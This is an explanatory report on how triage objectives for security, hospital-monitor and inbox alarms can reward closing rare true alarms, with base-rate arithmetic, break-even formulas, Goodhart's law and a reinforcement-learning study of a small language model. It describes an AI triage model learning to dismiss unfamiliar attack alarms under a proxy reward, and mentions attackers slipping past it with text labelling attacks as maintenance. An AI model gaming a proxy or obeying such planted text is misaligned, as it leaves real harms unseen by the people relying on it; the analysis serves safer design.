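# Triage objectives that reward quiet and bury rare safety alarms

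## Automated triage, false alarms and why organizations want less noise

Triage means deciding which alarms a person sees, in what order, and which are closed without anyone looking at them. An alarm here is any alert, ticket, report or message that may point to harm and is meant to get someone's attention. People used to do most triage, but software now does a growing share of it, using fixed rules, classifiers that learn from earlier alarms and, more recently, language models that read an alarm and write a verdict. Any of these systems can escalate an alarm (send it to a person), demote it (move it down the list or out of sight) or close it (end its handling without action).

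A security operations center is the team that watches an organization's computers and networks for intruders. Sensors compare traffic and logs with detection rules, and a match raises an alarm. Junior analysts look at each alarm first, close those they can explain and pass the rest to more senior colleagues. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) describe a typical case in which an account logs in from Seattle and, less than two hours later, from Moscow. A thief may have the password, or the employee may have switched on a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else.

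In an intensive care ward, a monitor at each bed tracks heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a value leaves its normal range or the rhythm looks abnormal. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) point out in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* that a patient brushing their teeth can set off the alarm for a stopped heart. Triage software tries to recognize noisy signals like this and keep them from setting off alarms.

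The third setting is a shared staff inbox that several people in a safety or personnel office read between other jobs. Nearly every message is routine, but once or twice a year somebody reports that a safety guard has come off a machine, or that a supervisor is signing off on inspections that never took place. That report may well be long, vague and unwelcome. The inbox may also receive reports of suspicious emails, and Microsoft has run a trial of an AI agent that sorts such reports.

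These places all have a few alarms that matter and a great many that look much like them. A rare safety signal is a true alarm of a kind that seldom occurs and is dangerous to miss.

### What can happen to an alarm

An alarm is true if there is real harm behind it and false otherwise. Triage either shows an alarm to a person or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Triage escalates it | Triage closes or demotes it |
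|---|---|---|
| True alarm | Somebody can act | A miss: nobody acts |
| False alarm | Somebody spends time on nothing | Nobody loses anything |

The people working the queue can't tell a real alarm that the system wrongly closed from a false alarm that it rightly closed, because they see neither. The mistake becomes clear later, when the harm does, and sometimes it is never discovered.

Recall is the share of true alarms that reach a person, and one minus recall is the miss rate. Precision is the share of escalated alarms that are true. The base rate is the share of all events, or of all alarms, that are true before anyone has sorted them. A buyer should check what "false alarm rate" means, because some authors use it for the share of harmless events that set off an alarm and others for the share of alarms that are false. The two can differ enormously.

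### The base-rate arithmetic

Suppose a detector watches 1,000,000 events, 100 of which are attacks, and flags 99% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless events. It raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so just under 1% of its alarms are true.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, brought this argument to computer security from medical testing. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test gives the right answer 99% of the time for the sick and the healthy alike. A patient who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy so outnumber the sick. Write b for the base rate, r for the share of real events the detector catches and f for the share of harmless events on which it errs. Bayes' theorem then gives the share of alarms that are true:

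precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When b is tiny, the term containing f dominates. In the example, raising r from 99% to 100% adds one true alarm, while halving f removes 5,000 false ones. Even after f is halved, fewer than 2% of the remaining alarms are true.

Axelsson's example was a small site that each day logs a million records and has two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be true, and Axelsson expected that staff would have stopped caring about them by then. Axelsson acknowledged that the inputs were assumptions, but the conclusion does not depend much on their exact values as long as attacks are rare.

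A less familiar consequence matters more for triage. A system that closed all 10,098 alarms in the first example without reading them would be right 99% of the time, so it would score highly on any test that counted correct verdicts, even though its recall would be zero.

### How much noise there is

Field measurements support the arithmetic. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) obtained 115.6 million network alarms from the security team of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The center averaged about 134,000 alarms a day from April 2018 to August 2020, and about 24,000 a day from December 2020 to July 2022, when its rules were better tuned. Later writers tend to quote these numbers as a daily range, but they are averages for two periods.

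In the later period, 1,114 of 14.4 million alarms, or 0.01%, came from successful attacks. Another 27% came from failed attempts. At least 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched what it was written to match but the activity had a legitimate explanation. The largest group of these came from outside firms that the center had hired to probe its defenses. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%, which may include unnoticed attacks, so the 0.01% covers only known successful attacks. In *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, security practitioners also attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers.

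Automatic blocking handled 45% of the Illinois center's alarms in the later period, which left about 13,764 a day for a team of nine. If all nine had worked an eight-hour shift every day and done nothing else, each would have had about 19 seconds per alarm. In practice, teams group alarms, skim them or ignore whole categories.

Intensive care is noisier still. Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients in 77 beds over 31 days and counted 2.56 million. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms of six heart-rhythm types against the stored signals and found 88.8% of them false, a figure often misquoted as covering all monitor alarms. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat. *Computational approaches to alleviate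 alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (Chromik, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2022) cites a range of 72% to 99% for alarms that are either technically false or of no clinical use. The review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* includes an estimate that reacting to alarms takes 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time.

Davison (2026), in *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored*, reports a survey of 250 professionals for Prophet Security, which sells AI tools for investigating alarms. Respondents' organizations left 28% of alarms uninvestigated on average, and 60% of respondents said that an uninvestigated alarm had later become a material incident. Forty percent said their organizations had disabled detection rules, or considered it, because they lacked the staff to follow up the alarms. The results depend on what respondents recall and are willing to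 say, and the sponsor gains from worrying answers, so the survey is useful mainly as a sign of what buyers are hearing.

### Whether overload itself causes misses

Frequent alarms take up people's time and may also lead them to miss the true ones. Drew and colleagues recount a patient's death at a prestigious American hospital, which the press reported in 2010. The monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators named alarm fatigue, in which constant alarms make people less responsive, as a contributing cause. Yang and colleagues cite the data breach at the retailer Target, where the security team received alarms but did not heed them.

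An experiment can partly separate the effect of alarm volume from that of poor staffing or bad luck, which cases like these cannot do. In *SAIBERSOC*, Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) had 124 students, nearly all in pairs, work as analysts in a university's real security center, and played recorded traffic with two attacks hidden in it. Half the groups used the default detection rules. The researchers switched off 2,753 rules for the other half, all covering policy matters such as the use of chat software and irrelevant to both attacks. One attack raised exactly one high-priority alarm, and 17 of 31 groups reported it with the policy rules off, compared with 9 of 32 with them on. The other attack raised many more alarms, and the difference between the groups (12 against 10) was well within chance.

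The decisive alarm was on the screen in both conditions, but many groups missed it among irrelevant alarms. For rare safety signals, this is a strong argument for filtering, because the quiet attack was the one whose detection improved with fewer false alarms. The subjects were students who knew that at least one attack was coming, so we don't know how large the effect would be in a working center.

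*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018), a nursing simulation, supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Thirty nurses and nursing assistants cared for mannequins while a monitor presented either 18 alarms or, with seven nonessential ones removed, 11. The share of alarms that participants addressed rose from 68.9% to 86.7%, and errors fell from 9.5% to 2.6% of the alarms they addressed. The drop in errors is more persuasive than the rise in the share addressed, which is hard to interpret. All eight alarms that required action were present in both conditions, and the published averages do not separate them from the rest, so the share could have risen simply because the alarms people tended to skip were gone.

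In Layman and Roden's experiment, 51 analyzed participants, mostly recruited through a university, judged 50 login alarms each. Half of the alarms were false for one group and 86% were false for the other. The group with more false alarms took 40% longer, and its median precision was 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the other group. But the groups caught a similar share of the true alarms, with median recall around 85% in both and no statistically significant difference. Most of the drop in precision would occur even if judgment stayed the same, because of the base-rate effect Axelsson described. Someone who catches 80% of true alarms and wrongly escalates 20% of false ones would have a precision of 0.80 on the balanced set and about 0.39 on the other.

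This narrows the overload argument but does not refute it. The task lasted under an hour, and participants could escalate when in doubt without penalty, as one of them described doing. Layman and Roden also note that Sawyer and Hancock found that people miss more malicious emails as such emails grow rarer, but saw the effect only when 99% of messages were harmless. That is close to the conditions in a real security center or staff inbox. Together, these results suggest that a moderate share of false alarms slows people down, and that an extreme share probably also makes them miss more real threats.

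People also filter alarms when no software does it for them. In their survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe analysts who cope by suppressing whole classes of alarm or by reading only those with a high severity label. If an organization refuses to automate triage, tired people still do it informally, usually without a record of what they skipped. A good filter is safer than that, but there is less evidence that particular filters are good. Only a small subset of the survey's 87 core studies tested a tool in live operations.

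The success of a hand-picked filter also does not carry over to an automated one. Rosso and colleagues knew which alarms their attacks would raise and removed only others, but a working filter does not have that knowledge. In the later period of the Illinois data, for example, three true attacks raised 1,101, 12 and 1 alarms, for a total of 1,114. The single alarm, for an insider using the center's machines to mine cryptocurrency, arrived on a day with 24,921 alarms in total. A filter that closed only that alarm would have a recall of 99.9% but would miss one of the three attacks.

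### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The owner of a triage system wants to catch harm and spare people's attention. Caught harm is slow and difficult to count, so the owner trains or judges the system on a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the owner wants, such as the time it takes to close a ticket. At first, improving the proxy also serves the owner's goals, because the easiest way to close tickets faster is to get rid of obvious junk. Once the junk is gone, the number can still improve if the system dismisses doubtful alarms, some of which are true. This can happen without malice, because training adjusts a model toward whatever raises its score, regardless of the score's purpose. People under pressure do something similar through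 a series of sensible steps. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) describes how analysts silence a noisy detection rule for one harmless program after another, with a sound reason each time, while nobody has the job of revisiting the exceptions.

Tuning an alarm filter to a proxy score can settle a safety question without anyone intending harm, as an example from intensive care shows. In *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit*, Au-Yeung, Sahani and colleagues (2019) used data from a public contest to train a model to suppress false alarms for five life-threatening heart rhythms. The contest's score penalized a missed true alarm five times as heavily as a false alarm. For each rhythm, the team varied the weight that training gave to a miss and kept the value that produced the best score. The chosen weights were between 1 and 1.4 times the weight of a false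 alarm. The final system had the highest score published up to then, but it also suppressed 12% of the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia in the contest's test data.

Au-Yeung and colleagues acknowledged that missed alarms can mean death, and that working out how much worse a miss is than a false alarm would take a lengthy analysis of the risks to patients and the strain on staff. They had not done that analysis and used a score that was already available. Most organizations that buy a triage system also rely on a weighting they haven't worked out, but are less open about it. A target for closure time or workload implies a weight for a miss, usually one that nobody has stated. That weight sets the break-even probability, which is the probability that an alarm is real below which closing it scores better than escalating it. Whoever sets the objective has to decide which outcomes should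 raise the system's score and by how much, because the software cannot decide that for them.

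## Working out when an objective pays for closing an alarm

The first step in designing or auditing a triage objective is to write down how it scores each of the four outcomes of triage. A few lines of algebra then give the break-even probability. It is worth calculating the break-even probability before training a model or signing a contract, because an objective that looks sensible can still have one that its owner would never have agreed to.

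### The formula

Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, given everything the system can see about it. Suppose that reviewing a false alarm wastes an amount c and that a miss costs L. Suppose also that people discover a miss with probability d, so that the objective charges for it only that often. Escalating then costs (1 − p) × c on average, and closing costs p × d × L. Closing scores better when p × d × L is smaller than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to:

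p < c / (c + dL)

This example uses c = 1, so losses are measured in wasted reviews, and L = 1,000. If a review takes ten minutes, a miss is as bad as wasting about 170 hours of an analyst's time, which is modest for a serious break-in. The break-even depends heavily on d.

| Share of misses discovered | Average charge for a miss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| One in 20 | 50 | 2% |
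| One in 100 | 10 | 9% |
| One in 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

In the last row, closing an alarm always scores better than reviewing it. Suppose 100 alarms each have a 1% chance of being true. Reviewing them all wastes about 99 reviews, while closing them all misses about one real incident, which does as much harm as 1,000 wasted reviews, so the owner should want them reviewed. But if people discover only one miss in 20, the objective deducts an average of 50 points for closing them all and 99 for reviewing them all. Closing them then scores better, though it does the organization about ten times as much harm.

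It is easy to overestimate d, because harm counts only if someone discovers it and traces it to the closed alarm in time to change the score. If a company grades its triage every quarter and learns of a theft after eight months, that miss does not affect the score. The value of d also differs between kinds of harm. Ransomware is hard to overlook because files stop opening, while slow copying of customer records may never be noticed. The same objective can therefore have a break-even near 0.1% for ransomware and near 100% for data theft.

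The cost of a review, c, varies with the team's workload, though it appears in the formula as a single number. For a team with time to spare, c is a few minutes' wages. Once the queue is longer than the team can read, each review displaces another, and c also includes the expected harm from the alarm left unread. An understaffed team may be unable to work to a break-even of 0.1%, however well its objective is designed, but it can still calculate what it gives up by stopping where it does.

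Many objectives award points instead of counting losses, and their break-even depends on only two differences in score. Let A be the points gained by escalating a true alarm instead of closing it, and B the points gained by closing a false alarm instead of escalating it. The break-even probability that the alarm is true is B / (A + B). Plain accuracy gives one point for any correct verdict, so A equals B and the break-even is 50%. The contest score that Au-Yeung's team used for heart monitors has a five-fold penalty for a miss, which lowers the break-even to roughly one in six. An objective that gives a point for each closed ticket has no break-even, because closing scores better even when the alarm is certainly true.

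### A constraint that ignores misses

Objectives that leave out misses also appear in careful research. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) compared three ways of ranking 74,909 alarms from a large Indonesian telecommunications operator, each with an analyst's verdict. The study's main requirement capped the share of escalated alarms that were false (one minus precision), at 10% in its strictest form. When several methods met the cap, the study selected the one with the lowest share of false escalations.

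One of the methods, an isolation forest, ranks alarms by how unusual they are. Its top 50 alarms were all real threats, but they made up only 0.1% of the 37,205 threats in the data. Its top 1,000 had a precision of 99.9% and a recall of 2.7%, and its top 10,487 had a precision of 95.9% and a recall of 25.7%. The method did well, because a list of 1,000 alarms can't contain more than 2.7% of 37,205 threats. But all three lists satisfy the cap, and the shortest one scores best on the quantity the cap measures.

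Ghifiardi and Rachman recognize this gap and recommend a longer list wherever a miss costs far more than a wasted review. They want future users to set explicit costs with the security team's leaders and use them to choose the list's length. Until someone does that, the constraint itself does not stop the list from shrinking.

### A reward that favors closing below 40%

A penalty for misses does not guarantee a low break-even. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained a small language model to triage alarms in a simulated company, using a reward that at first looks cautious. The company has 200 employees with 343 laptops and workstations, runs 23 services on 166 machines, and produces about 415,000 log events a day. Canale modeled it on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure and planted 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that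 resembles them, such as nightly backups or engineers using emergency access during an outage.

In the simulation, software first combines weak signals into alarms. The model then reads each alarm with up to 25 of the events behind it and some background, such as the person's job and usual hours. It answers "malicious", "benign" or "needs review". A "benign" verdict closes the alarm, and the other two send it to an analyst. Because Canale planted the attacks, a program could score every verdict against the truth.

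| Verdict | Alarm is an attack | Alarm is false | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (close) | −1 | +1 | 1 − 2p |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5p |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 | 1.5p − 0.5 |

Closing earns more than review when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, which is when p is below 0.4. Review earns more than "malicious" when 0.5p > 1.5p − 0.5, which is when p is below 0.5. Review is therefore the best answer only when p is between 0.4 and 0.5. For an alarm with a 30% chance of being an attack, closing earns 0.4 on average and review earns 0.15. This calculation, like Canale's own, leaves out the reward's further terms for citing the right log entries.

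In the general formula, A is 1.5 and B is 1, so under this reward, a miss is one and a half times as bad as a wasted review. Few security teams would knowingly accept that ratio, even though the reward penalizes closing an attack and gives partial credit for caution. With the other scores unchanged, a break-even of 0.1% would need a penalty of nearly 1,000 points for closing an attack.

The simulation also makes a 40% break-even look easier to reach than it would be in practice. Attacks accounted for 57% of the alarms in Canale's training set, but at the supercomputing center in Illinois, about one alarm in 13,000 came from a successful attack. For the probability of an attack to exceed 40% there, an alarm's details would have to be more than 8,000 times likelier under an attack than under harmless activity. With a break-even of 0.1%, 13 times likelier would be enough.

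### What the training did

The model was Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. Before Canale trained it, the model closed 84% of the attack alarms in a test set and 99% of the false ones. Canale first trained it on one pass through 1,208 labeled alarms, using supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce correct answers. Canale then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

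Reinforcement learning helped when the training data included every attack type in the test. The supervised model wrongly closed 26.9% of 186 attack alarms, and after reinforcement learning it wrongly closed 15.6%. The share of false alarms it closed fell only slightly, from 98.1% to 96.9%. These results come from a single run.

Canale then repeated the training without ten of the attack types. Four of those types produce alarms that reach the model, so the test included 83 alarms of types absent from its training. All the reinforcement-learning runs started from the same supervised model.

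| Training | Familiar attack alarms closed | Unfamiliar attack alarms closed | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one epoch | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Supervised, two epochs | 2% | 13% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning, original penalty (four runs) | 14–34% | 57–86% | 94–99% |
| Reinforcement learning, five-fold penalty (two runs) | 14–18% | 43–70% | 96% |

In all six runs, the model closed more unfamiliar attacks than it had before. This happened even in the one run, of the four with the original penalty, that also penalized the model for drifting from its supervised version. A second supervised epoch cut wrongful closures to about a third while the model closed as many false alarms as before, so more training is not harmful in itself.

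Canale cautiously suggests that this reward moves the model toward a particular readiness to close alarms, whether it starts above or below that level. Starting from the supervised model that had seen every attack type, closures fell from 27% to 16%. Starting from the one that had seen fewer types, closures of familiar attacks rose from 11% to between 14% and 34%. Because closures rose for familiar attacks as well, the table doesn't support the conclusion that reinforcement learning improves triage of known attacks at the expense of unknown ones.

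Of the 83 alarms for unfamiliar attacks, 56 concerned an employee using emergency access when there was no emergency, so this one attack type dominates the result. The supervised model closed 25 of these, and after reinforcement learning with the original penalty, the model closed between 41 and 55. These cases are hard because engineers use the same access legitimately during outages, and the instructions given to every version of the model include this as a common harmless explanation. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about this ambiguous kind of alarm than about unfamiliar attacks in general.

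### Whether the incentive explains the closures

The 40% break-even suggests an explanation. If the model learned that closing an alarm earns more reward whenever the probability of an attack is below 40%, it would most readily close alarms for attack types it has never seen, because it recognizes those least. Canale calls this a hypothesis. Testing it directly would require the model's estimate of p for each alarm, but every trained version reported a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because all the supervised examples contained that number.

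The published figures allow a rough check on the familiar types. In the run with the most closures, the model closed 39 more familiar attack alarms and 15 more false alarms than its supervised version had. Attacks made up 72% of the net increase, far above the 40% at which closing no longer raises the expected reward. In the other three runs with the original penalty, the share was between 40% and 58%. The counts are small, but a model that had learned to maximize the expected reward would have left many of those alarms open. The incentive may explain why closures increased, but not by how much. Chance probably contributed too, because only 18 to 39 of the 320 alarms in each reinforcement learning run changed the model at all.

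Canale also tried a more direct test, repeating two of the earlier runs with the same random seeds but raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5. With that penalty, closing an alarm should be worthwhile only when the chance of an attack is below about 15%. Closures of unfamiliar attacks fell from 57% to 43% in one run and rose from 68% to 70% in the other, and closures of familiar attacks barely changed. The training algorithm had cancelled much of the larger penalty, so these results are weaker evidence against the incentive explanation than they appear.

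### How training can cancel a penalty

The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each alarm eight times and scores each answer. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that answer.

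Suppose the alarm is a real attack, and the model answers "benign" once and "needs review" seven times. With the original penalty, the closure scores −1 and each review scores 0.5, so the closure is 1.3 points below the average. With the five-fold penalty, it is 4.8 points below. But the spread grows in the same proportion, so after dividing by it, the closure's advantage is −2.47 in both cases.

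When a group contains only closures and reviews, the size of the penalty has no effect. For the same mix of answers, a real attack pushes the model away from closing just as hard as a false alarm pushes it toward closing. The effective break-even in those groups is therefore 50%, whether the written penalty is 1, 5 or 1,000.

When a group contains all three verdicts, the penalty does have some effect, but more on reviews than on closures. With one closure, three reviews and four answers of "malicious" on a real attack, the five-fold penalty moves the advantage of the closure only from −2.30 to −2.46. The advantage of a review rises from −0.09 to +0.21, which encourages the model to hedge more.

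Two papers from other fields describe the same property. *GDPO* (2026), on training with several rewards at once, notes that GRPO gives a pair of answers scoring 0 and 1 the same advantages as a pair scoring 0 and 2. Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be −0.5 and 0.5 for the first pair and −1 and 1 for the second. *Plan-R1* (2025), on planning safe trajectories, warns that the division can distort training when the sizes of the rewards express priorities. This applies to alarm triage, where the size of the penalty for a miss expresses a priority.

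Alarms that the model always closes are a harder problem. If all eight answers to a real attack are "benign", they all get the same verdict score, so every advantage from the verdict is zero and the model learns nothing from its mistake. The model can therefore keep closing some rare kind of alarm no matter how large the penalty is. An auditor who has calculated the break-even should also check whether the training algorithm rescales the scores, and how often the model's answers to true alarms differ enough for it to learn from them.

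Reinforcement learning for triage can reward the investigation without scoring the verdict. *I2C-GRPO* (Zloof, Shuster and colleagues, 2026) applied GRPO to another version of Qwen3-4B but rewarded the questions it generated during an investigation. An answer scored well if it pursued findings that a panel of larger models had ranked as important, and there was no explicit penalty for either kind of wrong verdict. On one set of alarms about attempts to overwhelm a website with traffic, the trained model wrongly flagged 3.15% of harmless alarms, compared with 10.27% for the larger GPT-5-mini. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.869, compared with 0.701 for GPT-5-mini.

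The formula can't be applied to such a reward. The break-even point then depends on the model's existing tendencies and on a second model that checks its verdicts, so an owner would have to infer it from which alarms the finished system closes. The approach avoids rewarding closure, but it doesn't heavily penalize a miss either.

### Which kind of Goodhart failure this is

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure diverges from the goal behind it. The distinction is useful here because triage fails on ambiguous alarms and rare ones for different reasons, and the two failures need different fixes.

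The main problem with ambiguous alarms is what Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart. Any imperfect measure is partly noise, so picking the cases with the most extreme values also picks those with the most noise. Suppose 2,000 login alarms look much alike and 3% of them are true. A noisy model rates half of them at 1% and half at 5%, for reasons unrelated to which ones are true. If the break-even is 2%, the model closes the 1,000 alarms rated at 1%. Its ratings imply 10 misses, but there will be about 30.

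*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, calls this the easiest kind to beat and advises readers to "just use Bayes". In the login example, that means pulling each estimate back toward the average for similar alarms. All 2,000 alarms then have an estimate of 3%, which is above the break-even, so a person sees them. But better estimates are not enough if the break-even is too high. At a break-even of 40%, even a perfectly calibrated model would close all 2,000 and miss 60 true alarms.

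Extremal Goodhart fits rare alarms better. In this form, optimization moves a system into conditions where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant say this can happen because people had too few observations to learn the true relationship, or because the relationship is different in the new region. Both can happen in triage. A model learns from thousands of examples that a pattern is harmless, then assumes the same for an attack type with few or no examples, where the pattern means something else. Canale's omitted attack types are an artificial version of this. Pulling estimates toward the average makes the problem worse, because the average comes from the harmless majority.

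The two failures can overlap. The emergency-access alarms were ambiguous to any reader and also absent from the model's training, so both probably contributed.

In causal Goodhart, somebody changes the measure without affecting the goal. For example, closing a ticket reduces the number of open tickets but does nothing about an intruder. Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with aims of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant include in this category incentive schemes that backfire, such as the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. An analyst whose bonus depends on closures has a similar incentive. Attackers can exploit the measure too. In Canale's simulation, some attacks got through because the attacker had described them as routine maintenance in text the model read.

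These categories describe how a measure fails but not how much damage follows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this depends heavily on the gap between measure and goal, especially on how often the gap is extremely large. If very large gaps are frequent enough (a long-tailed distribution), pushing the measure too far can harm the goal, whereas otherwise it might only stop helping. In triage, the gap is the harm from misses that the score leaves out. It is zero on most days and enormous on a few, which looks like the harmful case, although nobody seems to have measured the distribution for a working triage system.

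### What happens to a goal the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study objectives that include only some of the things their owner cares about. In their model, the world has several attributes, and the owner is better off with more of each, but limited resources mean the owner can't have unlimited amounts of all of them. A machine optimizes a proxy that includes only some of these attributes.

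Their first theorem states that if the optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a better score, so the state would not be final. In triage, the attributes might be short queues, fast closure and recall of rare safety signals, with analysts' attention as the shared resource. If the objective covers only queues and speed, recall of rare signals ends at zero.

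A second theorem gives the conditions under which the owner's losses grow without limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the researchers' example of a content recommendation system, the owner gains at first, then the gains level off and turn into losses. A triage project could follow the same course and look like a success for its first few months.

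Triage meets some of the theorems' assumptions better than others. The resource limit forces a trade-off only once the easy improvements are gone, and Rosso's team still had some to make when it switched off irrelevant rules. The theorems also assume that the machine optimizes the proxy completely. Real training stops early, and Canale's runs made few updates, so recall may fall a long way without reaching zero. If the omitted attribute is recall, the second theorem doesn't transfer literally, because recall can't go below zero. This limits the loss, though the limit may still be catastrophic for a hospital or a chemical plant.

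A more important gap for a buyer is that the theorems cover only attributes the proxy omits completely. An objective that penalizes one miss in 20 has not omitted misses, so the break-even formula describes it better. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) covers a related case, in which an objective includes the true goal but also gives a small reward for something that is only a step toward it. In its main example, the best-scoring policy stays at the intermediate step indefinitely, because the small reward arrives continually and the large one rarely. A quiet queue is an intermediate step of this kind. Suppose an objective gives one point for every quiet day and 100 for catching an intruder, and one intruder comes each year. If catching the intruder requires a noisy queue all year, a policy that keeps the queue quiet scores 365 points, while one that catches the intruder scores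 100.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. One is to forbid the machine to change the omitted attributes, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. For triage, that would mean holding recall at its present level while improving everything else. The other is to let the owner observe the state of the world and revise the proxy at regular intervals, always including what matters most at the time. If the machine also wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the owner revises the proxy, the owner is sure to gain for as long as some attributes matter more than others.

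Both remedies require that somebody can see the omitted attribute. In triage, the evidence of falling recall is true alarms that nobody opened, so an owner who waits for complaints before revising the objective will learn of only a fraction d of the misses. If d is 1/20, triage will close 20 real incidents, on average, for each one the owner hears about.

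## Closure time and analyst workload as targets

Closure time and analyst workload are convenient targets because an organization can read them from its ticketing software without waiting for anyone to discover a missed alarm. Their main defect is that they don't measure misses, so wrongly closing a true alarm usually improves both figures.

### What the clock covers

Security centers have no common standard for measuring time. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of adopting language models in security work, takes its definitions from SOC-CMM, a framework practitioners use to assess a center's maturity. Mean time to pick up runs from detection until triage begins. Mean time to analyze runs from the start of triage until the analyst finishes with the alarm. Mean time to respond starts only when someone identifies an incident and ends at the handover to incident responders.

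Pick-up time ends before the analyst reaches a verdict, so a hasty verdict shortens it only indirectly, by freeing the analyst for the next alarm. Analysis time falls with every quick dismissal. Response time excludes attacks that analysts closed during triage, because nobody identified them as incidents, so a center can miss its hardest cases and still report an excellent response time.

Suppose an analyst handles 95 routine tickets that take 5 minutes each and 5 doubtful ones that take 120 minutes each. The 100 tickets take 1,075 minutes, a mean of 10.75 minutes per ticket. If the analyst instead closes the doubtful tickets after 5 minutes each, the mean drops to 5 minutes, and the entire reduction comes from the tickets that most needed the time.

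| What changes | Mean (minutes) | Median (minutes) | Slowest five tickets (minutes each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.75 | 5 | 120 |
| Routine tickets take half as long | 8.4 | 2.5 | 120 |
| Routine tickets take no time at all | 6 | 0 | 120 |
| Doubtful tickets get 5 minutes each | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Even if software handled every routine ticket instantly, the mean closure time would be 6 minutes. If a manager sets a target of 5 minutes, analysts can't meet it while spending two hours on each doubtful ticket.

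The saving is 575 minutes, or nearly ten hours of work. If each doubtful ticket has a 10% chance of being true, an average of one true alarm is missed for every 200 tickets. The mean closure time does not reflect that miss. Like a point for each closed ticket, a closure-time target has no break-even probability above which investigating a doubtful ticket scores better than closing it.

Alarms without a precedent are likely to be slow to close, because an analyst can't settle them by looking up what happened last time. *SherAgent* (2026), which describes a system for investigating attacks, found that more than half of the alarms it examined at a working security center were of a kind that had not occurred before. In a staff inbox, the slow message is the long, vague one that somebody has to check by phoning people.

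If escalation stops the clock, the analyst can escalate the five doubtful tickets after 5 minutes and reach the same mean without closing them, though senior colleagues get a longer queue. If the clock runs until somebody closes the ticket, escalation raises the mean, and the easiest way to lower it is to dismiss tickets quickly.

The failure looks like success on a dashboard because mean closure time has halved, analysts close more tickets per shift and the backlog shrinks. The slowest tickets disappear when analysts stop investigating, but better tools can also shorten hard investigations. Their disappearance is therefore a reason to reopen some of the hard tickets, but not yet proof of neglect. A median target does less damage than a mean target because the median stays at 5 minutes whether the doubtful tickets get 5 minutes or 500. For the same reason, the median would not reveal the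 neglect.

Real closing times are skewed too, though less so than in the example. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) timed 108 tickets that analysts in a live security center closed with the help of an AI companion. The three analysts who closed enough tickets to compare had median times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes, and a quarter of each analyst's tickets took longer than 13.4, 23.3 and 40.8 minutes respectively. Two of the three were faster than their estimates for working by hand, but the comparison is rough because the measured times included interruptions and the estimates covered only working time. Closing times also don't measure whether the verdicts were right.

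### Whether speed targets change what analysts do

Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* reports that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks analysts under pressure to close tickets quickly will dismiss alarms as false instead of investigating them. Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC* reports his view that such measures are popular because managers can easily explain them to people outside security. Chismon sees many organizations, so his opinion is informed, but he is not reporting a measurement.

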